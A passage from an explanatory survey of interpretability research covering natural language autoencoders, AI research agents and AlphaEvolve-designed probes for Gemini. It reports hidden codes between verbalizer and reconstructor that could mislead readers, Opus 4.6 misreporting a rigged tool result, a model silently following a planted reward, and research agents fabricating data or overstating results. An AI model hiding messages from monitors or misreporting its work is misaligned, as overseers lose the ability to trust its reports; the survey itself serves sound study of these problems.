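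This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the words it samples. A small change in a weight changes the chance of writing "rabbit", but the word is either there or not. The verbalizer therefore trains by reinforcement learning. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares explanations of the same activation with one another. Suppose four explanations lead to errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, and each reward is the negative of the error. The average reward is −0.15. Subtracting it from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first explanation more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the middle two about as likely as before.

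The verbalizer's objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from its warm start:

maximise: average r − β · KL(verbalizer now, verbalizer after the warm start)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 if the verbalizer gives every possible next token the same probability as it did after the warm start, and it grows as these probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set β to 0.01 when they trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B.

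The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Outsiders have had similar results with the published code and with their own. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.75 on three open models. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by a developer who goes by ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps.

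NLAs take a lot of compute to train and to run. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or about 580 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues needed less than a sixth as many GPU-hours to train an activation oracle for a much larger model. An NLA also writes around 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a thousand-token document would take half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

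### What keeps the text readable

The loss L depends only on how close ĥ is to h. An explanation in fluent English and a string of gibberish get the same reward if the reconstructor can rebuild h equally well from either. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs started producing garbled text while their FVE went up.

Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. We can take any NLA, consistently swap words in its explanations, so that "dog" always becomes "contract" and vice versa, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it does anything else. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a reader would now think a text about dogs is about contracts. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

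The verbalizer's explanations stay in English because of the warm start and the KL penalty. It starts out writing summaries, and the penalty discourages it from moving away from that style. The effect is strong enough that the explanations keep the summaries' layout of short paragraphs under topic headings throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the text would probably still degenerate with enough optimisation, though they haven't seen this happen in their runs.

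A code could also hide inside readable text, for example in the order of the paragraphs or the choice between two synonyms. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, keeping the meaning the same. They then gave the new versions to the reconstructor and measured how far the FVE fell. Shuffling would destroy a code in the ordering, and translation would destroy one in the exact English words. All these changes caused only small drops, which didn't grow as training went on. The FVE fell further when the researchers removed contradictory statements or cut the explanations to two or three sentences. Both edits take out information, so a drop was expected and isn't clear evidence of a code.

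These tests can't detect every kind of code. If a verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the text is about a lamp, a paraphrase or a French translation will still mention a mirror, and the reconstructor can still use it to rebuild the activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in small models that read stories built from a template, where the correct description is always known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on, even though training had begun with correct descriptions. Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained alongside that verbalizer. The score depended on the coded wording in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the replacement. True statements kept their effect.

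Denamganaï similarly replaced the reconstructor in two of the NLAs that Anthropic released. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor used the explanations as well as the original one did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some of the tests, which suggests that this pair shares some private conventions. Replacing the reconstructor is a stronger check than paraphrasing, and an auditor who relies on an NLA would do well to run both.

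### Four cases with outside checks

An explanation can have a low reconstruction error and still be wrong about what the model was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and then testing them by other means. Four case studies, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, show how this works.

Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 internally represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit, and Opus then ended the second line with "starving rabbit".

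To test whether this plan had any effect, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two rebuilt activations as a steering vector, which they added only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. They also tried a more direct test, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where they could use an NLA for the layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

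Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one transcript, the explanations repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it and hardly mentioned any others.

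This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. A model could learn this by accident if the prompts in its training data were translated into English but the replies were left in their original language. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this.

Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus misreported the tool's result as 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and fell back on it. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

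They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it answered, it drew on both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly on its own.

In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, NLA explanations described thoughts about a grader that the model never mentioned in its output. To study this in a simple setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the NLA explanations did mention it.

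The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that even numbers were penalised, turned the edit into a steering vector and added it at a single token, the end of the tag containing the reward code. Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not specify whether to answer with odd or even numbers, whereas the edited text for the rhyme contained "mouse" and may simply have made that word more likely.

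However, changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment doesn't seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also question whether the experiment shows that the model has beliefs. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may just respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The result links the state to the choice of number, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards some answers.

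The four checks differ in how independent they are of the NLA. In the rhyme and reward cases, the steering vector came from the NLA's own reconstructor, so the check uses part of the method it is testing. The malformed training data and the attribution graph don't depend on the NLA. The training data is the more impressive of these two, because nobody knew about it until the explanations prompted them to look. Four chosen cases can't show how often an NLA's hypotheses are right.

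### An independent version and its author's doubts

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, proposed a similar system in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. In March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper, Chalnev published a working version for Qwen3-8B in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The term "cycle-consistent" comes from machine translation, where a text translated into another language and back should end up close to the original.

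Chalnev's design is nearly the same as Anthropic's. One fine-tuned copy of the model describes an activation in up to 128 tokens, and another rebuilds the activation from that description. For the warm start, Chalnev used about 50,000 examples of the kind that activation oracles train on, whereas Anthropic used summaries. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions per activation and a KL penalty.

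The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, which can correspond to a much lower FVE. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 gives a squared error of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. If the lazy guess has an error of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the FVE is 0.2. The descriptions were still specific enough for Chalnev to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases.

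Chalnev was much more reserved than Anthropic. The descriptions usually got the topic and structure of the text right but replaced the details. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. Simple probes trained on the same activations always did better than a language model that answered the same questions from the descriptions. The probes scored 88.5% on the sentiment of film reviews, and the language model scored 72.5%. On the language of a text, the probes scored 99.5% and the language model 50.7%, which is no better than chance, though adding other languages to the training text raised the language model's score to 78.5%. A probe could read the first digit of two-digit answers every time at the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 =", but only 52% of the descriptions contained it.

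Chalnev thinks the training signal is at fault. It rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and the easiest such text to produce is a guess at the passage the target model was reading. Like an activation oracle, the describing model may also output its own inferences as if they were the target's, for example by solving an arithmetic problem itself. Anthropic's NLAs are larger and had more training, but they use the same training signal.

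### Evidence that verbalizers read more than the text

Verbalizers that only guessed at the surrounding text should fail on vectors that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four of Anthropic's released NLAs and about 30,000 word analogies. For each analogy, the researchers combined the activations for three words, as in king − man + woman, and gave the result to the verbalizer. The explanations named the missing fourth word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

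The activation for "woman" alone might have led the verbalizer to mention a queen, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked only at analogies where the third word's own activation never led to the answer. The combined vector still led to the answer 77% to 82% of the time when the activations were taken at the words themselves. At later tokens the effect was weaker and, in the smaller models, depended partly on the third word.

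This makes it possible to describe the difference between two models. The same researchers took copies of a model fine-tuned to hide a secret word and subtracted the original model's activations from each copy's. For most of the copies, the verbalizers' explanations of the difference named the word, though the verbalizers had trained only on single activations from the original model. They did less well on copies trained to give harmful advice. There they beat a baseline that uses only the model's outputs, but they did not beat the best existing methods for comparing models.

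Bazzani and Mossing found another sign that explanations can add something. They asked Qwen3-8B when a passage from an old book was written, what an essay author's first language was, and how old a blogger was. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's explanations of its activations than from the text. So the activations contain information that Qwen doesn't use when asked for it, but that a fine-tuned copy of Qwen can put into words. This advantage depends on the target model being weak, however, since Claude Opus 4.8, given only the passages, did much better than Qwen did with either.

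### Whether a better score means a better description

The view rests on the assumption that descriptions improve as reconstruction does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by asking whether a reader could recover known facts from the explanations, such as the topic of a text or how it continued. Scores on all five tests rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 explanations went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. But the Opus NLA did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE of the three, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs describes its target better.

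Even within a single training run, the reconstruction score can rise while explanations get worse on some tests. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve runs of 500 steps each. Results on every test improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising and explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but they became worse at naming the method behind a maths answer and the period of a book. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an explanation has limited room, and that training gradually replaces facts that do little for the reconstruction with facts that do more. If they are right, the best point to stop training depends on what an auditor wants to find.

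Competition for space also helps the score filter out statements that have no connection to the activation. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) added a sentence to every summary in the warm start, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to end each explanation with it. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely, since it used up tokens and gave the reconstructor no information.

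A reconstruction score doesn't filter out statements that are connected to the activation but false. When Zhang and Turner had Claude write false summaries for the warm start, the finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although nearly all its claims were still implausible. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA whose warm start had covered only the end of the text reached 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in Qwen3-8B, where a reconstructor trained on only the last twelve tokens of the original text, with no explanation, reached 0.64. Quoting the end of the passage can therefore earn a large part of the score, and what an auditor is looking for may make up very little of the rest, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that an explanation conveys 70% of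 what a model is thinking.

Lek and colleagues point out a more technical gap. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess, so its best strategy is to point towards the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. If μ is that average, the lowest error it can expect is

2 − 2 |μ|

and anything in the explanation that leaves μ unchanged earns nothing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But right and left cancel out, so μ is zero with or without the explanation, and the expected error is 2 in both cases.

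Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right, so it earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful to a reader as ordinary ones, with fewer unsupported claims and writing faults. But the reward still comes from a reconstructor that trains alongside the verbalizer, so a pair that consistently swapped "dog" and "contract" would score just as well.

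## The view that AI agents can do the experiments of interpretability research

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both feed an activation into a model that describes it in words. Other researchers think that feeding activations into a model matters less than running experiments. An agent can guess what a feature represents, write some texts that should activate it and some that should not, look at the measurements and revise its guess. Any capable model can read such measurements, so the agent doesn't have to be related to the model it studies. If this view is right, interpretability will improve as AI systems become better experimenters, whether or not they are good at introspection.

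### Early agents

In 2023, researchers, most of them at MIT, presented FIND (function interpretation and description), an early test of the idea. An agent built on a language model received a function whose inner workings it could not see. It chose inputs, saw the outputs and wrote a description of the function, which a separate model compared with the true description. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* gives the example of a synthetic neuron that responds to ground transportation. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", finds that "car" gives the highest value, and then tries planes and boats to find out whether the neuron responds to all transport.

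The agents did better than earlier methods but failed to describe almost half the functions accurately. They often missed details where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Giving them relevant inputs to start from helped a lot.

Several of the same researchers then built MAIA (2024), an agent that studies real vision models by generating and editing images to find out what a neuron responds to. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built on this work in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, which presents an agent for language models. The agent has one loop for improving a feature's label and another for finding features.

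### Improving labels

The labelling loop starts from an ordinary automated label. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the target and scores the label on seven measures, such as whether a language model can use the label to pick out activating texts, and how far apart the activations are between the two sets of prompts. Then it looks at the weakest scores and writes a more precise label. After up to four rounds, the agent keeps the label with the best average rank across the seven measures. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

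One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the activating texts were in informal French.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a revised label scored highest for 79% of features, compared with 83% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% for GPT-4o mini. But four revisions competed against one original, so a revision would win 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently. Gemini's revisions did no better than that, and GPT-4o mini's did worse. The real chance level is probably below 80%, because revisions of the same label resemble one another. Comparing one final label with the original on new texts would be a fairer test.

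Scores from so few prompts are also noisy. Two of the revisions for the French feature mean almost the same thing, that it responds to informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. For one of them, the feature was 2.24 standard deviations more active on the prompts that should activate it than on the controls. For the other, it was 0.72 standard deviations less active.

### Finding features

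The second loop starts from a request such as "find features related to Spanish" and a set of prompts in labelled groups. It has four steps:

1. The agent records how active every feature is on every prompt, evens out differences in scale between prompts and takes logarithms.
2. It compresses each prompt's long list of activations to at most 200 numbers and links the prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, the prompts with the most similar lists.
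3. An algorithm splits the resulting graph into communities, which are sets of prompts with many links among themselves.
4. For each group and each feature, a statistical test compares activations inside the group with activations outside it. The agent keeps features with a large difference that survives a correction for running thousands of tests.

A language model then screens the candidates and rejects nearly all of them. For Semitic languages, 6 of 3,394 survived.

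The graph recovered the languages of 10,000 prompts better than standard clustering did, with an agreement score of 0.315 against 0.130 for the best alternative, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in a smaller run with 17 languages, agreement fell to about 0.03, and the default settings produced 271 communities. Since the user supplies the group labels anyway, most of the method's usefulness probably comes from the statistical test.

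The most convincing result comes from a small model whose neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons that help it close quotation marks in Python code. The agent found two of them in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed responds to single and double quotes alike, so a test that compares the two could not have found it. This kind of search finds only features that differ between the groups the user thought to compare.

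### Explaining circuits

A label describes one feature, but models produce behaviour through many parts working together. A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together carry out a task. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers whose circuits come from known programs, so that the researchers could check the agents' answers. One of these models computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

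The agent HyVE receives a circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each part of the circuit, it inspects the activations, forms a hypothesis about what the part does and designs an intervention, such as activation patching, to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to a limit of three. Finally, it assigns each part one of five roles and describes the whole task.

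Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned roles most accurately, getting 79% right. Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro described tasks most accurately, getting 83% right. Describing what each part does was harder, and no model scored above 0.59 out of 1.

The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. In a sample of 17 parts, the three strongest models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

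An agent can also get the right answer without doing the experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it which steps to follow. It described about 77% of them correctly, the same as HyVE did with the same model. It intervened on the target in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only looked at activations, and in the remaining 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the target. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the agent tested anything, so a reader has to check the record of what it ran.

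Results on the small models may also overstate some agents' ability. On a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best at describing tasks in the small models, got one part right and seven wrong, often because it treated signals that only correlate with the answer as causes.

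### Mechanist

HyVE starts from a circuit that someone else has found. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that starts from a research topic. Four agents work in sequence under a coordinator:

- The hypothesis agent searches about 13,000 papers and posts on interpretability, along with a database of 43 million papers from other fields, and proposes something to test.
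- The experiment agent plans and runs the test. It has a library of 32 methods in 11 families, including probes, SAEs, activation patching and circuit discovery. Each method comes with code, instructions and a list of common failures.
- The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed runs and that the conclusion holds with other methods, data or models.
- The iteration agent decides, with a review from GPT-5.4, whether to send the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision.

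In the case studies, all four ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and people set the goals and the criteria for success.

To measure Mechanist's reliability, Wang and colleagues asked it to test the main claims of 16 recent papers without giving it the papers. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on data, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. The library seems to have helped. When a claim required a particular steering method, Mechanist used it, whereas Claude Code substituted a different one.

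Its best-supported finding is about how models handle people's false beliefs. The model reads a prompt in which James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. It must then answer either where the final is or where James thinks it is. The model is right if it gives the correct location a higher probability than the other, so guessing would score 50%.

In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist ranked the attention heads by how strongly the answers depend on their weights, then set the output of the top heads to zero. Removing one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on reality fell from 78% to 71%. Removing three other heads cut accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The model's predictions of ordinary text hardly got worse, and removing random heads had little effect.

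Wang and colleagues conclude that models have separate heads for their own beliefs and for beliefs they attribute to others. The evidence that these heads matter is good, but the second result has a simpler possible explanation. Without the three heads, the model nearly always names James's city, whichever question it gets. The heads may favour what the model learned in training over claims in the prompt, with no special role in tracking beliefs. Testing prompts that contain a false statement without attributing it to anyone would help distinguish these explanations.

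Mechanist found similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. Larger models relied on more heads for questions about reality, with about 25 in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B compared with three in the smaller models. Amplifying the heads also helped larger models less, with a net gain of 3.5 points in Pythia-2.8B compared with 8.8 in Pythia-1B.

The paper's more alarming result has weaker evidence behind it. Mechanist reports that a model trained on safe-looking laboratory advice from an unsafe teacher model gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time, against 18.3% with an ordinary teacher. This result comes from three training runs and doesn't identify a mechanism. The paper also names the teacher inconsistently, as Qwen3.5-9B in the main text and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. The discrepancy matters because the standard experiment requires the teacher and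 student to start from the same model.

### SAEScientist-Bench

Mechanist chose its own hypotheses, so it is hard to say how many good ones it missed. Tan and colleagues instead gave ten agents the same 20 search tasks and compared their choices with features that human experts had picked. Each task names a concept and a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the agent must submit the one feature out of 131,072 that best represents the concept. The tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers. The concepts include six languages, cats, tax filing and weather forecasts.

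An agent can send up to 64 texts at a time and see either which features they activate most or how active particular features are. It doesn't see the experts' choices or the evaluation texts, and it can't steer Gemma during the search. Each search can last up to 60 minutes.

The submitted feature gets three scores. The rank score compares its strength with that of the experts' feature. For each evaluation text about the concept, Tan and colleagues average a feature's three highest activations and rank it against the whole dictionary. Then

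rank score = 100 × 2 r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

where r is a feature's average rank. If the experts' feature has an average rank of 10 and the agent's has 30, the score is 100 × 20 / 40 = 50. Submitting the experts' own feature gives 100, and a feature that ranks ahead of it scores more than 100.

The selectivity score measures how reliably texts about the concept activate the feature more than control texts do. The controls include near misses, such as English sentences about Portuguese. The score equals 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random control, with ties counting half. If p is 0.95, the score is 90.

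To calculate the steering score, Tan and colleagues steer Gemma with the feature while it follows 20 unrelated instructions. GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in each reply, from 0 to 4. The score is the average gain over the higher-rated of two baselines, ordinary replies and replies steered with a random vector, as a percentage of the maximum rating of 4.

| Source of the feature | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
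|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
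| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The top three agents differ by no more than the variation between runs. All the agents were close to the experts on selectivity, and some of the remaining gap is an artefact, because the experts had checked most of their features on the same texts that the evaluation uses. On steering, the best agent scored only a little over half as much as the experts.

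Features found by agents can score higher than the experts' features, though. For property listings, the experts' feature scored 39 on steering, while two features that agents found scored 90 and 94. The feature that scored 94 also made 52.5% of Gemma's replies repetitive or incoherent, which the steering score doesn't take into account.

### Why a feature that detects a concept may not produce it

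The SAE's equations explain part of the steering gap. A feature's activation depends on its row of the encoder matrix W, whereas steering adds the feature's direction d, and the two don't have to point the same way. Even when they do, later layers may not use what steering adds, or may use it for something else.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often a feature's trigger and its effect differ. Their agent, DAFI, writes a separate description of each. It tests the trigger description with prompts that fit it and near misses that don't. It tests the effect description by changing the feature's strength and recording which next tokens become more or less likely. It then describes how the trigger and effect are connected and revises whichever part scores badly.

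Of the 215 Gemma-2-2B features where both descriptions passed these tests, only 29.3% had the same meaning for input and output. Another 63.7% had different but related meanings. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no clear connection between the two meanings. One of these activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

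These percentages depend on how strictly one reads "the same meaning". Liu and colleagues count a feature as different if it activates on game mechanics and promotes "balance" and "nerf", though the two are fairly close. But someone who wanted Gemma to write about tourism in general would still get a list of destinations. When Liu and colleagues used DAFI's descriptions to choose features for steering, the steering scores were 30.5% higher than with an earlier selection method, averaged over looser and stricter cut-offs. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench might also have chosen better features if they could have tested the features' effects.

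A good steering score doesn't prove that a feature has the same effect at its usual strength. In one search, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a Portuguese feature whose activation on the Portuguese evaluation texts was between 2.6 and 10. Tan and colleagues added it at every token with a strength of 160, at least 16 times its activation on those texts. Gemma then answered in Portuguese, and the feature scored 88.75, slightly more than the experts' 85.

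### How agents misread their measurements

The agents often designed good tests. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.9 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.5. It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected the candidate.

The same model could also ignore its own results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, it wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its candidate feature activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but the model submitted it anyway. The feature's steering score was 0. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, measured an activation of 70.25 on a patient history with no symptoms and called the response negligible.

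In 27 of its 60 searches, Claude Opus 5 tested the experts' feature and then chose a different one, so searching for longer would not have fixed this. Some such choices are defensible, yet the benchmark can penalise them. In Sol's tests, the experts' Portuguese feature was more active on an English sentence about the language than on actual Portuguese, so Sol chose a weaker feature that stayed at zero on the English sentence. That feature matched the experts' on selectivity and beat it on steering, but its average rank was 643, against 13 for the experts' feature. This gave it a rank score of 4 and lowered its overall score to 64.

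People who use agents for everyday research report similar mistakes. *You and Your Research Agent*, a 2025 account by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes agents as biased towards optimism. Some made up data when a bug blocked them. Others presented a poor result as "meaningful signal" or mistook a bug that produced 100% accuracy for a breakthrough. An agent writing software can run a test suite to check its code, but research has no equivalent.

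Goodfire's remedy is to have a second agent, preferably built on a different model, criticise the first. In one case GPT-5 found an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement as replication, though agents built on one model could all make the same mistake. Checking the results still takes human time, which Goodfire calls the main bottleneck.

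### What would change if the agent studied itself

In all of these experiments on internals, the agent and the target were different models. Claude, GPT, Gemini and other large models ran the experiments, mostly on small open models such as Gemma, Pythia and Llama. Outsiders have little choice but to study open models, because only the companies that develop the leading closed models can examine their internals. When Mechanist asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro its questions about James, it could record only their answers.

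Using the same model as agent and target might change less than expected. The agent would still receive activations as numbers from a software tool. Sharing the target's coordinates would help only if the tool inserted the activation into the agent's own layers, as an activation oracle does. The agent might form better first hypotheses, since models can often predict their own answers better than other models can, as Li and colleagues found in their experiment with hints. But better hypotheses could also make it easier to skip the experiment, as Claude Code did with four of the circuits.

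The larger risk is that the agent and the target share blind spots. Claude Opus 5 rejected the "cat" feature because it distinguished copycats from cats. If Gemma confused the two, an agent with Gemma's weights might never include that control. An agent that shared the target's reasons to hide something would be a more serious problem for safety evidence.

Researchers could measure the advantage directly with two open models of similar ability that both have SAEs. Each model would search its own features and the other's, the design Li and colleagues used to compare explainers. If each did better on its own features, that would be the first sign that self-access helps with experiments as well as descriptions.

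## Interpretability methods designed by AI systems

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench and Mechanist used tools that people had built, but AI systems have also started to build interpretability tools, including new kinds of probe and new ways of training SAEs. The usual set-up, often called autoresearch, needs only what *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) calls "a task and a grader". The system writes a new version of a program, runs it, gets a score and decides what to try next, sometimes thousands of times. The agents that Tan and colleagues tested never saw their scores during a search. Seeing a score after every attempt makes autoresearch systems very good at raising it, though a higher score doesn't always mean a better method.

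### A search for probes that read Gemini

Google uses probes to help detect when people ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because Gemini computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to check each prompt.

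Long prompts are difficult for a probe because it has to turn the activations at every token into one score, and a prompt can contain a single harmful request among a million tokens of harmless code. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

They started from an attention probe. A small network turns the activation at each token j into a vector y_j, and each of the probe's heads computes a weighted average:

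head score = Σ w_j (v · y_j), with w_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_k)

The learned vector v scores each token, and the learned vector q determines how much that token counts. The probe adds up its heads' scores. Suppose q · y is 5 for one suspicious token and 0 for every other token. Since exp(5) is about 148, the suspicious token gets 60% of the weight among 100 ordinary tokens, but only 0.15% among 100,000. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long ones.

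Kramár and colleagues gave this probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to improve programs. The search repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a changed version.
2. The new probe trains on short prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
3. An automatic evaluation measures its errors on other prompts, including long ones.
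4. The programs with the lowest errors become examples for later rounds.

One large run tested about 2,500 probe designs to minimize the largest of several weighted error rates. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 4 for missed attacks. A probe that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts therefore scored as badly as one that missed half the attacks.

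Early in the run, AlphaEvolve replaced the weighted average with a maximum. Each head now used only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text around an attack no longer diluted the score. The researchers had come up with the same idea themselves and called it MultiMax, but AlphaEvolve's version also learned how much each head should count. AlphaEvolve's more complicated final design multiplied each token's scores by learned gates, used both the highest and the lowest value across the prompt, and added training penalties that kept the weights small and the heads different from one another.

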